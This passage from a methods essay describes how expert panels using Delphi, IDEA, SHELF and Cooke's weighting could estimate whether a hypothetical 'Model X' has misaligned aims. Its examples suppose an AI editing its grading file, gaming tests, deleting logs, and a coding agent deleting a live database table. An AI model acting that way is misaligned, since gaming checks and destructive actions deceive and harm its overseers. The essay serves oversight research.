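Shiller and colleagues do not endorse the 8%, because it depends heavily on the starting probability. Someone who accepted the ratio of 0.43 but started at 50% would end at 30%. Shiller and colleagues put more trust in the direction of each change and in the ranking of the systems, which held up when they varied the starting probability. A panel on misaligned aims could publish its combined likelihood ratio beside its final probability, so that readers with other starting probabilities could calculate their own final ones.

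The median for language models also depended on the choice of stance, ranging from 2% on views that emphasise biology or electromagnetic fields to 57% on a view that emphasises complex thinking. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), which proposes another Bayesian framework for AI consciousness, predicts this split and recommends that researchers spread their confidence over several levels of theory. Experts who disagree about what an aim is could produce a similar spread, which an average would hide. The organisers should either define "aim" in the question or report a separate answer for each definition.

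The model has two further weaknesses that a panel on aims would share. It treats related indicators as more independent than they are, so it may count some evidence twice, although grouping them under shared features reduces this problem. Some indicators also presuppose part of the answer. Experts' judgments about whether a language model has "consistent preferences" depend on what they think a preference is, and those sympathetic to machine consciousness may be more likely to say yes.

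Shiller and colleagues checked their model against cases where they thought the answer was clear, and it rated humans high and ELIZA low. Getting these easy cases right gives only modest support for the model's result on a harder case between them. AI models that researchers have deliberately built with hidden aims could provide a similar check for a panel on misalignment.

### The evidence file

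For Model X, the evidence file would contain behavioural test results, transcripts, the model's statements about itself, findings about the network's internal workings, incidents in real use, a description of the training and any outside reviews. Under EFSA's approach, experts receive the evidence in a convenient form and have enough time to review it before they make estimates. An AI model's transcripts alone may run to many thousands of pages, so the panel needs summaries with links to the originals.

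Each entry should describe what happened separately from any interpretation of it. For example, an entry should read "the model deleted the log in six of 40 runs" rather than "the model tried to cover its tracks in six of 40 runs", because the experts should judge the model's intent for themselves. Each result should include the total number of runs, and the file should include clean runs as well as alarming ones. An entry should also note anything it shares with other entries, such as a simulated environment or an automated grader, so that experts can avoid counting the same quirk more than once.

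The file needs an index of every relevant test, including those whose results the panel does not have. Anthropic's staff survey, in which a missing answer counted as a negative one, shows what can go wrong without clear labels. A simple scheme would be:

| Label | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Complete | The panel has the full result and the transcripts |
| Summarised | The panel has a summary and knows who wrote it |
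| Redacted | An outsider has read the full text and states whether the hidden part would favour either answer |
| Withheld | The test took place, but the developer has not released the result |
| Not run | Nobody has carried out the test |

A developer may have good reasons to withhold details, such as security or user privacy. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop favoured disclosure in tiers, with the details going to trusted technical bodies and the broader findings to the public. A panel could work the same way, with members reading material that the published file only describes.

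Who selects the contents matters even more. Workshop participants worried that developers report successes and leave out failures, which can badly mislead a panel. Suppose a developer has run 20 independent audits of Model X, each with a 30% chance of raising a warning if the model has a misaligned aim and a 10% chance if it does not. Six audits raised warnings, but the developer shows the panel only five that did not, without mentioning the rest. An expert who starts with a 20% probability that the model has a misaligned aim, and takes the five audits for the whole record, will correctly calculate a likelihood ratio of (0.7 ÷ 0.9)⁵, or 0.28, and end at about 7%. With all 20 results, the same expert would have reached 84%.

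Selective evidence would lead every member of the panel to make the same error. Staff may leave out a warning in good faith because they believe it came from a faulty test.

The best protection is to have an independent group, rather than the developer, select the evidence. The group can agree on the list of tests before anyone knows the results, obtain the log of all runs, and draw transcripts at random as well as taking those that staff have flagged. The developer can add comments but not remove entries. Jackson and colleagues' participants warned that an organisation should not provide services to a developer and later audit it, which would rule out some of the groups that know the models best. Barrett and colleagues recommend outside challengers for safety cases because developers have blind spots about their own systems. A panel could appoint a challenger to look for tests missing from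 the file and explanations the developer has not considered, and give the challenger's report to the experts before they write down their first estimates.

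## Running the panel: Delphi rounds and the IDEA protocol

Once the experts have the question and the evidence file, the organisers need to find out what each of them thinks. In meetings, people influence one another in ways that have little to do with the evidence. If the head of a well-known laboratory opens with "about 5%", a junior researcher who privately thinks 60% may say 20%, or nothing at all. The Delphi method uses rounds of questionnaires instead of a meeting. *Use of Delphi in health sciences research* lists its key features as anonymity, repeated rounds, controlled feedback and a statistical summary of the group's answers.

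*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the method to study 24 kinds of AI risk. The team, based mainly at MIT, recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025. They did not ask about any particular model, but their choices show what each step involves.

### The steps of a Delphi study

Organisers begin by deciding who counts as an expert. Saeri and colleagues required at least two years of relevant work or three substantial research contributions. They found people through their database, referrals, professional networks and a public self-nomination form. Of the 826 people they invited directly or through colleagues, 163 (20%) completed the survey. The researchers acknowledge that people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. A panel on Model X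 could have the same bias, or the opposite one if the people most worried about the developer refused to work with it. The organisers could roughly check for either bias by asking everyone who declines for a quick estimate.

Each expert then answers alone and writes down the reasons. Because no one speaks first, this prevents anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first number one hears. It also records what each person thought before hearing from the others. In the MIT study, experts spread 100 percentage points over five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, and could add comments. For a question about a model's aims, the reasons should be compulsory, so that the other experts have more than a number to check. An expert might write, for example, "30%, because the model stopped editing the grading file once we locked it."

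Next, the organisers send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons. Anonymity keeps experts from deferring to rank and lets them change their minds without embarrassment. It could also help a developer's employee give an estimate the developer would dislike. According to *An introduction to Delphi studies and consensus methods for genetic counselors*, some researchers share every comment, while others share only those from people with unusually high or low ratings. Sharing every comment seems better for a question about aims, because two experts can both give a 25% probability of misaligned aims for opposite reasons. One may have started lower and found the evidence alarming, while the other started higher and found it reassuring.

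Saeri and colleagues sent charts of the answers, the experts' comments, and AI-written summaries of those comments. According to one summary, some experts thought AI systems have no true goals. An expert objected that this took too human a view of agency, and gave the example of a coding agent that deletes a table from a live database while working through its own list of subtasks. The expert counted this as an AI pursuing a goal in conflict with a human one. Under the definition written for Model X, the deletion would more likely be a mistake. Organisers can use an exchange like this to clarify the question before the next round.

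The experts then revise or keep their estimates. Saeri and colleagues pre-filled each expert's earlier answers to save time, but this made it easiest to change nothing, so an unchanged answer may reflect fatigue as well as conviction. A panel with only one or two questions has time for its members to write each estimate from scratch.

Organisers should also decide before the first round when to stop. They can fix the number of rounds, as the MIT team did, or stop when the answers agree or stop changing. Stopping at agreement is risky because the rounds can continue until the minority gives in. *Delphi Technique in Health Sciences* reports the criticism that aiming for consensus can reproduce a shared way of thinking and leave too little room for new findings. A better rule for Model X would be to stop after three rounds, or earlier if no one's estimate changes by more than five percentage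 points between rounds, and to publish any remaining disagreement.

People who drop out can make a panel appear to converge. In the MIT study, 214 of the 272 experts (79%) completed all three rounds. Suppose eight members of a panel of ten say 10% and two say 60%, for an average of 20%. If the two leave before the last round, the average falls to 10% and the disagreement disappears, although nobody has changed their mind. The organisers should publish the last estimate of everyone who leaves.

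### IDEA: a discussion between two private estimates

In a classic Delphi study, the experts never meet, so the facilitator has to pass important information between them, as OTexts' *The Delphi method* points out. This is slow when the evidence is complicated. An expert who misreads a transcript in the first round may not learn of the mistake until weeks later, and only if someone else mentions that transcript.

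The IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate") allows the experts to talk. As its developers explain in *Who to Trust?* (2018), a diverse group of experts first investigates the questions, clarifies what they mean and gives private estimates. The experts then compare their estimates and discuss the differences with a facilitator's help. Afterwards, each expert makes a second private estimate, and the organisers combine these using a mathematical rule. The experts don't have to agree. In *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*, which used the protocol to rank emerging issues in bioengineering, the discussion was meant to establish a shared understanding of terms, and scores stayed anonymous in both rounds to limit peer pressure.

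For quantities, IDEA uses a question with four steps. Suppose the organisers ask in how many of 100 new test runs Model X will edit the file that grades its work:

1. What is the lowest plausible number?
2. What is the highest plausible number?
3. What is your best guess?
4. How confident are you that the true number lies between your lowest and highest?

People who give a best guess first tend to stay close to it when they add a range, which makes the range too narrow. Asking for the two ends of the range first makes experts think about why the number could be low and why it could be high. The last step lets them choose their own level of confidence, which most people find easier than building a range that is 90% likely to contain the answer.

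The ranges are then hard to compare, because one expert may be 60% confident and another 95%. Organisers can rescale them to a common level:

new lower end = best guess − (best guess − lowest) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)

new upper end = best guess + (highest − best guess) × (common level ÷ stated confidence)

If an expert answers 5, 40, 15 and 70%, the 90% range runs from 15 − 10 × 90/70 to 15 + 25 × 90/70, or about 2 to 47. The rule is crude because it assumes that a range widens in proportion to confidence, and it can produce impossible values, such as a negative number of runs, which the organisers have to cut off.

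A yes-or-no question needs only three steps, in which the expert gives the lowest plausible probability, the highest, and a best guess. A member of the Model X panel might answer 5%, 50% and 20%. The range is best read as how far the expert thinks more evidence or thought could reasonably move the 20%. It can't be right or wrong in the way a range for test runs can, because Model X either has such an aim or doesn't. A colleague who answers 15%, 25% and 20% has the same best guess but considers the matter more settled, and the facilitator should ask why.

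### SHELF: agreeing on one distribution

The Sheffield Elicitation Framework, or SHELF, also begins with private judgments but ends with a single answer from the whole group. As Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020) describe it in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, the experts practise on a toy problem, then declare their interests, expertise and sources of evidence. Each gives a minimum, a maximum, a median and the two quartiles for the unknown quantity, and the facilitator fits a probability distribution to each expert's figures. The group then reviews and discusses the individual distributions and tries to agree on a single distribution.

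Experts who disagree strongly may never agree on a single distribution. In SHELF, they therefore describe what a "rational impartial observer" would believe after seeing all their evidence and hearing the discussion. An expert who isn't persuaded by a colleague's argument can still accept that such an observer would take it seriously. The experts also examine and accept the resulting distribution, whereas a formula for combining their judgments can produce one that none of them finds sensible.

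SHELF suits quantities whose meaning is clear, such as the share of coding tasks in which a model games its tests. It is less suitable for judging whether a model has misaligned aims. Suppose half the panel thinks Model X's behaviour is a habit and says 5%, while the other half thinks it reflects an aim and says 60%. An impartial observer might reasonably say 30%, but readers also need to know that the panel was split and what it disagreed about. Williams and colleagues note that a group with two main hypotheses may prefer to produce two distributions. This would preserve the split, but someone would still have to combine them.

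IDEA is the better choice for Model X because it lets experts question one another about difficult evidence without having to agree. However, people can often guess a colleague's estimate from that colleague's comments in the discussion. If the panel includes junior researchers or the developer's own staff, the organisers can hold the discussion in writing under pseudonyms, which restores some of the anonymity that Delphi provides.

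### Are the answers more accurate?

The main review of the early experiments, *The Delphi technique as a forecasting tool* (Rowe and Wright, 1999), found that Delphi groups did better than unstructured alternatives in most comparisons. Delphi groups beat statistical groups, in which people answer once and the researchers combine the answers, in 12 studies, lost in two and tied in two. They beat ordinary discussion groups in five studies, lost in one and tied in two.

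If Delphi had no effect and each untied study were a coin toss, a result at least as good as 12 to 2 would occur less than 1% of the time. A result at least as good as 5 to 1 would occur about 11% of the time, so the evidence that Delphi beats ordinary discussion is much weaker. These counts also don't show how large the improvements were. Rowe and Wright found no consistent evidence that Delphi outperformed other structured procedures, which suggests that having some structure matters more than which structure is used. *Introduction to Paper and Commentaries on the Delphi Technique*, published with the review, adds that validation studies were few and often left out the relevant conditions, making it hard to tell which features of Delphi improve accuracy.

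Evidence on IDEA is encouraging but comes largely from people who developed or used it. *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020* cites research in which sharing information made Delphi-style forecasts more accurate, and early studies in which IDEA performed well relative to prediction markets. *Reimagining peer review as an expert elicitation process*, by researchers who helped develop the protocol, reports that IDEA has helped groups predict accurately which research findings will replicate. This task somewhat resembles judging a model's aims, since experts examine indirect evidence about a hidden fact, but other researchers can check a replication prediction by repeating the study. Accurate predictions also don't show that the discussion helped, because the same people might have been just as accurate before it.

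Williams and colleagues compared equal weights, Cooke's method and SHELF as ways of combining experts' judgments during the planning of a clinical trial for motor neurone disease. All three did better than the individual experts, and SHELF did best. This was a single elicitation, though, and SHELF's advantage may have come from the discussion rather than from the requirement to agree.

### Agreement and accuracy

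Estimates usually move closer together between rounds, and it is tempting to take this as a sign of progress. But a panel can converge on the wrong answer. Suppose five experts estimate in how many of 100 runs a model will cheat, and the true number is 30. Their median is 50. After the feedback, some of them move halfway towards it:

| | Estimates | Range | Average | Error of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
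| First round | 28, 34, 50, 70, 88 | 60 | 54 | 24 |
| The two least accurate experts move | 28, 34, 50, 60, 69 | 41 | 48 | 18 |
| The two most accurate experts move | 39, 42, 50, 70, 88 | 49 | 58 | 28 |

The experts agree more in both cases, but their average improves only when the least accurate ones change their estimates. Revision therefore helps when the experts who know less revise more. That pattern is plausible if experts have a fair sense of how much they know, since someone who has barely looked at the transcripts should give way more readily than someone who has studied them. The pattern fails when the badly informed are also the most confident.

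Written reasons can help because they give experts grounds for changing their estimates, whereas a median shows only where the middle of the group is. If the expert who said 28 points out that the model cheats only when it can see the grading file, and that most of the new tasks hide it, everyone else has good reason to go well below 50. Reasons help much less if everyone has made the same mistake, as when all five experts have read the same faulty summary.

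Researchers have less reason to expect this self-correction on questions about a model's aims. Weather forecasters find out within a day whether a forecast was right, so they learn when to trust their own judgment, but someone who has judged the aims of ten AI models may never have found out whether any of those judgments were correct. The organisers can at least ask seed questions in both rounds and check whether the second answers are closer to the truth. If they aren't, the panel's first estimates on the target question deserve as much attention as its final ones.

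### What panels have said about AI risk

One of the 24 risks in the MIT study was "AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals or values". Experts rated the severity of a risk only if they claimed expertise in it, and 125 of the 272 claimed expertise in this one. On average, the raters gave a 9% probability of catastrophic harm from this source within five years if governments and companies made pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce AI risks, and about 17% if governments and companies continued as they were. Catastrophic harm meant, for example, more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses.

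The 17% is an average of very different views. Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the probability of catastrophic outcomes, and that misalignment was among the more disputed risks. Some comments described the risk as implausible with current types of AI. One expert thought misalignment was likely to arise and go undetected, making a catastrophe "quite likely" without new safeguards. Another expected smaller harms from many narrow systems rather than a disaster from one powerful system. Two rounds of feedback made these differences easier to see but did not resolve them.

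Saeri and colleagues stress that the averages summarise what experts believe and are not calibrated frequencies. The participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions, and earlier research found that specialists often give much higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than successful forecasters do. The risk categories overlap, so harm from misaligned systems could also count under "dangerous capabilities", which participants gave a 21.5% probability of catastrophe.

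The 17% cannot be turned into a probability that Model X has misaligned aims, because a model can have such aims without causing a catastrophe, and the figure covers every AI system in use over five years. If 100 models each had the same independent chance of causing the catastrophe, that chance would be about 0.2%. If all 100 shared one flaw from similar training, each model's chance could be close to 17%. The experts did not have to say which of these they had in mind.

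SaferAI ran a smaller study with more detailed questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) asked nine cybersecurity experts how AI would change one type of cyberattack. SaferAI broke an attack into parts, and the experts estimated each part given an AI system's scores on standard tests of hacking ability. Following the IDEA protocol, the experts made two rounds of estimates with a facilitated discussion of the main disagreements in between, and gave a range around each best guess.

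The experts differed greatly in how confident they were in judging their own uncertainty. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, varied much more than their estimates of probabilities. But probabilities can only lie between 0% and 100%, so the smaller spread doesn't necessarily mean that the experts agreed more about them. Estimates of 0.1% and 10%, for example, are less than ten percentage points apart but differ by a factor of 100. The variation also grew as the test tasks became harder. Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers from their risk models to make decisions at this stage.

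SaferAI asked what criminals could do with a capable AI system, so its study provides little evidence of how well experts can judge what a system would do on its own. The MIT experts considered unintended goals, but they had no shared evidence file on any one model. Neither study tested whether experts who read the same transcripts can distinguish a model with misaligned aims from one without them. Testing that would require models whose aims the organisers already know.

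## Scoring experts with Cooke's classical model

After the last round of a Delphi study or an IDEA panel, the organisers often give every expert's estimate the same weight. Cooke's classical model instead weights experts by how well they do on the seed questions. It treats each expert as a statistical hypothesis and measures how well the true answers support that hypothesis.

### Three numbers for each question

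Suppose the organisers have already tested an older system, Model Y, and ask the panel in how many of 100 runs it edited the file used to grade its work. Ana, one of the experts, gives 15, 25 and 45 as her 5%, 50% and 95% quantiles. This means she thinks there is a 5% chance that the true number is 15 or lower, a 50% chance that it is 25 or lower, and a 95% chance that it is 45 or lower.

Her numbers divide the possible answers into four bins: up to 15, 15 to 25, 25 to 45, and above 45. These bins have probabilities of 0.05, 0.45, 0.45 and 0.05. The boundaries differ between questions and between experts, but the four probabilities are always the same, so the organisers can score answers about runs, days and dollars together. The target question about Model X has a yes-or-no answer, so applying the resulting weights to it takes a further step.

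### The calibration score

Once the organisers have the true values, they count how many fell into each of an expert's bins. Over 20 seed questions, a well-calibrated expert should expect about one true value in the lowest bin, nine in each of the middle bins and one in the highest. The calibration score measures how easily chance could explain a departure from this pattern. The formula, set out in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, starts with the relative information between the observed shares s and the stated probabilities p:

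I(s, p) = s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)

This is zero when the shares match the probabilities and grows as they diverge. An empty bin adds nothing to the sum. With N seed questions:

calibration score = probability that a chi-square variable with 3 degrees of freedom is at least 2N × I(s, p)

There are three degrees of freedom because the four shares must add up to 1, so any three determine the fourth. The score is a p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a mismatch at least this large if the expert's probabilities were right.

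Ana's 20 true values fall 1, 10, 8 and 1 into her bins, so the observed shares are 0.05, 0.5, 0.4 and 0.05. The outer terms are zero, and the relative information is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.45), or about 0.0056. Multiplying by 40 gives 0.22, and her calibration score is about 0.97. Her colleague Ben's true values fall 4, 6, 6 and 4 into his bins, so eight of the 20 lie outside the ranges he thought were 90% likely to contain them. His relative information is 0.311. Multiplying by 40 gives 12.4, and his calibration score is about 0.006.

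Other patterns show what else the score penalises:

| True values in the four bins | 2N × I | Calibration score | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 10, 8, 1 (Ana) | 0.22 | 0.97 | None |
| 0, 10, 10, 0 | 4.2 | 0.24 | Ranges slightly too wide |
| 3, 7, 7, 3 | 6.1 | 0.10 | Ranges somewhat too narrow |
| 4, 6, 6, 4 (Ben) | 12.4 | 0.006 | Ranges much too narrow |
| 0, 4, 11, 5 | 14.0 | 0.003 | Estimates too low |

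A perfectly calibrated expert can receive any score between 0 and 1, with an average of about 0.5. The gap between 0.5 and 0.97 may therefore be luck, but other things being equal, the classical model would give the higher scorer almost twice the weight. The chi-square calculation also assumes that the seed questions are independent. When they are related, well-calibrated experts can receive undeservedly low scores, as Calleo (2026) shows in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*.

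### The information score

An expert can be well calibrated and still give ranges so wide that they are of little use. The information score therefore rewards narrow ranges. For each question, the organisers find the smallest interval that contains every expert's quantiles and the true value, then usually extend it by 10% of its width at each end. They compare the expert's distribution with a flat one over this interval:

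information = p₁ ln(p₁/r₁) + p₂ ln(p₂/r₂) + p₃ ln(p₃/r₃) + p₄ ln(p₄/r₄)

Here r is each bin's share of the whole interval. The expert's score is the average over all the seed questions.

Suppose the panel's lowest figure on the question about Model Y is 10 and its highest is 60. The extended interval then runs from 5 to 65. Ana's bins take up 10, 10, 20 and 20 of its 60 units, which gives her an information score of 0.43. Ben answers 20, 25 and 30, so his bins take up 15, 5, 5 and 35 units and his score is 1.31. Doubling an expert's score roughly corresponds to halving the distance between the 5% and 95% quantiles.

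Ben's information score is 1.31 whether or not the true number is near 25, because the score doesn't depend on whether the expert is right. But a high information score can't make up for poor calibration. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, note that information scores within a panel typically differ by a factor of about three, while calibration scores differ by several orders of magnitude. Calibration therefore dominates when the two scores are multiplied, and information mainly separates experts who are about equally well calibrated.

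### From scores to weights

An expert's weight before rescaling is:

weight = calibration score × information score, if the calibration score is at or above a cut-off; otherwise zero

The organisers then divide each weight by the total so that the weights add up to 1. If Ana's and Ben's average information scores are the same as their scores on the Model Y question, her weight is 0.97 × 0.43, or 0.42, and his is 0.006 × 1.31, or 0.008. After rescaling, Ana has 98% of the weight and Ben has 2%. If the organisers set the cut-off above 0.006, Ben would have no weight.

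The choice of weights matters when Ana and Ben disagree. Suppose each gives the same quantiles as before for a new, untested model. Ben thinks there is a 5% chance that it will edit the file in more than 30 runs. Ana's answers imply a chance of about 39%, if her probability is spread evenly within each bin. The combined chance is 22% with equal weights and 38% with performance weights.

To choose the cut-off, the organisers try every level that would exclude a different set of experts. At each level they combine the remaining experts' distributions in a weighted average, called a linear pool, and score the pool on the seed questions as if it were another expert. They keep the cut-off that gives the pool the highest product of calibration and information. Ten experts give at most ten combinations. Cooke's theory required a cut-off but did not say where to put it. In *Response to discussants*,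 Cooke (2008) credits the statistician Simon French with this method of choosing it.

The organisers could get an even higher score by searching directly for the weights that maximise it. But Cooke (2016), in *Supplementary Online Material for Cross Validation of Classical Model*, reports that weights found this way generally do not reflect how well each expert performed. An expert's influence would then look haphazard, and experts might be tempted to skew their answers towards the outcome they wanted.

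A common variant, called item weights, recalculates each expert's weight for every question using the information score for that question alone. An expert who knows little about a question can give a wide range and so receive less weight on it.

Colson and Cooke describe a study that applied the whole procedure to invasive species in the Great Lakes. Nine experts estimated how much damage species carried by ships had done to fishing, wildlife watching and water supplies. Before the official figures came out, they also answered 13 seed questions, such as how many pounds of fish commercial boats had landed in 2006. Their calibration scores ranged from about two billionths to 0.45. On the target questions, the expert with the lowest calibration score gave the narrowest ranges, and the one with the highest gave the widest.

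Only two of the nine experts received any weight, 65% and 35%. Their weighted pool scored 0.93 for calibration on the seed questions, while an equal-weight pool of all nine scored 0.04. The two methods gave similar median estimates of damage, but the equal-weight pool's 90% ranges were on average 34% wider.

### How well experts do on the test

Most experts score poorly on calibration. Colson and Cooke collected 33 professional studies carried out between 2006 and March 2015, on subjects from volcanoes to airport safety. Of the 320 experts they scored, 233 had calibration scores below 0.05. If all 320 had been perfectly calibrated, about 16 would have scored that low by chance. More than half of the experts scored below 0.005, and about a third below 0.0001. A later collection of 49 studies, including these 33, had similar results, with 390 of 530 experts below 0.05.

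About 80% of the 33 studies had at least one good performer, with a score above 0.05, and about two-thirds had two or more. But a review of six expert panels, cited by Colson and Cooke, found that experts' ratings of one another tracked years of experience and publication records but not performance. A Model X panel of the most cited alignment researchers could therefore be badly calibrated, and it would take seed questions to find out.

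### Do the weights improve the answer?

In 31 of the 33 studies, the performance-weighted pool had a higher combined score (calibration times information) than the equal-weight pool. It was better calibrated in 26 and more informative in 32. But these comparisons used the same seed questions that had set the weights, which gave performance weighting an advantage.

For a fairer test, researchers hold back some of the seed questions, set the weights with the rest, and score both pools on the held-back questions. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, set the weights with 80% of each study's seeds. In a study with ten seeds, they set the weights with eight and tested them on the other two, repeated this for all 45 ways of choosing the eight, and averaged the results. Performance weights had the higher combined score in 26 of the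 33 studies, which would happen about one time in a thousand if the two methods were equally good. Their typical advantage was a factor of 1.44, compared with more than 3 when researchers used the same seeds to set and test the weights.

The results varied a lot between studies. Performance weights scored about seven times as high as equal weights in a study of flight crew errors, but less than half as high in one on the effectiveness of surgical procedures. The advantage was larger when the panel's best expert was well calibrated, which makes sense, since performance weighting relies on good judgment already present in the panel.

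Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to the collection of 49 studies, and performance weights beat equal weights in 42. Performance weights had a slightly worse average calibration score on the held-back questions (0.43, compared with 0.54 for equal weights), but they won because their ranges were narrower by enough to outweigh the difference.

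Whether this is an improvement depends on how the answer will be used. A regulator planning for a typical year of food poisoning may accept a little more overconfidence in return for a much narrower range, but a company deciding whether to release Model X may not if it mainly fears that the panel will miss a danger.

Evidence on how close the pools' central estimates come to the truth is mixed. In the 49 studies, averaging the experts' medians gave a typical error 1.65 times that of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool. This implies that performance weighting reduced the error by only about 11% compared with equal weighting. Most of the gain over averaging medians came from asking experts for full distributions and combining those. These comparisons also appear to use the seeds that set the weights. A 1996 experiment, which Cooke mentions in his reply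 to critics, found no significant difference between the two pools in how close their medians came to the true values.

Cooke is an author of all the main tests described here. The data are public, but an independent comparison would be more convincing. The independent comparison by Williams and colleagues, in which SHELF did better than the classical model, covered a single elicitation.

### Clemen's objection

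Robert Clemen, a decision analyst at Duke University, tested performance weights on held-back data in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008). He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and tested the new pool on the question he had removed. Performance weights did better than equal weights in nine of the 14 studies he examined. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favorable would occur by chance about 21% of the time, so Clemen had little reason to think that the weights helped.

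Cooke checked half of Clemen's figures and found them correct, but argued that the test was biased against performance weights. When a question is removed, the experts who got it wrong gain weight because their wrong answer no longer counts against them, and this gives them more influence over the pool's prediction for that question.

Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and another gives it 0.2. After five heads and five tails, a simple weighting by past success gives them equal weight, and their pooled forecast correctly gives tails a probability of 0.5. If the tester removes one tail, the first expert appears to have done better and gets four times the other's weight. The pooled forecast then gives tails a probability of only 0.32, and the tester scores it on the missing tail. The same happens with heads and tails reversed when the tester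 removes a head. Over all ten tosses, this bias makes the probability that the pooled forecast gives to the observed results about 100 times too low.

For his own test, Cooke took 13 older studies with at least 16 seeds each, split the seeds in half and used each half to predict the other. Performance weights did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. This would happen by chance about 0.5% of the time if the comparisons were independent, but they weren't fully independent because each study supplied two comparisons with the same experts.

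Other researchers who removed one question at a time got conflicting results. Shi-Woei Lin and Chih-Hsing Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in 28 studies but none when they expanded the set to 40. Colson and Cooke point out that some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from those the standard software produces. Cooke's reply to Clemen is persuasive about the bias, and the later tests on 33 and 49 studies largely resolve the original doubt about the combined score. Those tests also support part of Clemen's case because, according to Williams and colleagues, he too found that performance weights gave more informative but less well-calibrated results.

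### Does the score reward honest answers?

Clemen also asked whether the weights give experts a reason to report their true beliefs on each question. Cooke's weight is an "asymptotically strictly proper" scoring rule, which means that over a long series of questions, experts can maximise their expected score only by stating what they really believe. On a single question or over a short series, they might have a higher expected score if they stated something else.

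An expert could raise their calibration score by giving deliberately absurd answers. Suppose all 20 true values fall inside an expert's ranges, ten on each side of the median. The calibration score is 0.24. If the expert had instead made one range far too high and another far too low, one true value would have fallen below its range and one above. The other 18 would have fallen inside their ranges, nine on each side of the median, and the score would have been a perfect 1. The honest way to raise the score would have been to give narrower ranges.

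Some critics would prefer to score each answer separately, using a rule that rewards honesty, and then add up the scores. Cooke objects that such a rule can favour a badly calibrated expert. In his example, two forecasters each give probabilities of rain for 1,000 days, assigning 5% to 100 days, 15% to another 100, and so on up to 95%. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it never rains on days given less than 50% and always rains on days given more. The second forecaster's probabilities are a poor match for how often it rains, yet a standard rule scores that forecaster higher, at 0.835 against 0.665.

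Many people planning a picnic would prefer the second forecaster, who was on the right side of 50% every day. The two kinds of score reward different skills. A panel on Model X needs probabilities that readers can take at face value, which favours Cooke's choice. It also needs experts who can tell a model with misaligned aims from one without them, an ability that calibration does not measure directly.

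Neither kind of score prevents a more worrying form of dishonesty, in which an expert with a stake in the outcome answers every seed question honestly, earns a high weight and then slants the answer to the target question. The organisers have to address this risk when they choose the panel and check its members' written reasons.

### Are there enough seed questions?

Experts in the 33 studies answered between seven and 17 seed questions, most often ten. Scores based on so few answers are unstable. If one of the four true values below Ben's ranges had been just inside them, his calibration score would have been 0.026, about four times as high. If one of the four above his ranges had also been inside, his score would have been 0.10, and his share of the weight would have risen from 2% to 25%. Williams and colleagues cite a calculation by Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe that detecting a difference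 of 0.1 in calibration between experts would take 1,546 judgments.

Supporters of Cooke's model reply that the experts differ by much more than that. The best calibration score in a panel is typically at least 10,000 times the worst, so even a crude test can separate them. The number of seed questions also had almost no correlation with how well the weights did on held-back questions, although the studies covered only a narrow range of seed counts.

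Cooke and colleagues tested whether luck could explain such large differences. They randomly shuffled each panel's answers among its experts, so a "scrambled" expert might have one person's answer to the first question and another's to the second. If experts differed only by luck, the scrambled panels would look like the real ones. The researchers made 1,000 scrambled panels for each of the 49 studies and compared them with the real panels on several measures. On average calibration, 20 of the real panels ranked above 95% of their scrambled versions, whereas luck alone would produce two or three. The researchers estimated that luck might be enough to explain the differences in about a fifth of the studies.

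The shuffling test is good evidence that some experts are consistently better at stating their uncertainty, at least across the seeds in one study. It does not show that a particular panel's weights are right. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, with 20 experts and 16 seeds, Cooke and colleagues recalculated the weights for each of the 560 ways to leave out three seeds. Eight experts received some weight at least once, and for seven of them the share ranged from none of the weight to all of it, depending on which seeds were left out. The researchers conclude that their tests validate the weighting method, but not any specific set of weights.

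A panel on Model X should therefore try to use 20 or more seed questions, and publish how its answer changes when it leaves some out. If dropping two seeds moves the answer from 10% to 50%, readers should put little trust in it.

### One expert with all the weight

Choosing the cut-off to maximise the pool's score often leaves very few experts in the pool. A single expert received all the weight in 13 of the 33 studies when weights could vary by question (item weights), and in 15 when the weights were the same for every question. Organisers may find it hard to justify recruiting a dozen specialists and then using one person's answer.

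Cooke maintains that giving an expert no weight does not mean rejecting them. In his view, a smaller group has already captured what the unweighted experts could contribute, and adding them would only dilute it. Results on the held-back questions in the 49 studies offer some support for this. The typical advantage over equal weights was a factor of 2 when the best expert received all the weight and 1.4 otherwise.

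These results come from questions about quantities, many in fields with a long record of measurement. On a question about a model's aims, a single expert's answer may depend on one reading of one transcript or one theory of what an aim is. If the theory is mistaken, seed questions about test runs would not reveal it, and nobody else in the pool would offset the error.

Organisers can avoid this outcome by setting the cut-off low enough for everyone to receive some weight. Willy Aspinall, who has used the method widely for volcanoes and other hazards, prefers this approach. Cooke considers it "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but says it has worked well in practice. A low cut-off would not help much with a panel like Ana and Ben's, where Ben's 2% makes almost no difference.

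Colson and Cooke suggest a more useful check, which is to test the weights on seed questions held back when setting them. If performance weights do better than equal weights only on the questions used to set them, the organisers may have reason to use equal weights for that study. A panel on Model X could adopt this rule before anyone answers a question, and publish both the weighted and equal-weight results with each expert's scores. If the weighted result is 8% and the equal-weight result is 30%, readers need to see both, and to know whether the 8% is one person's opinion.

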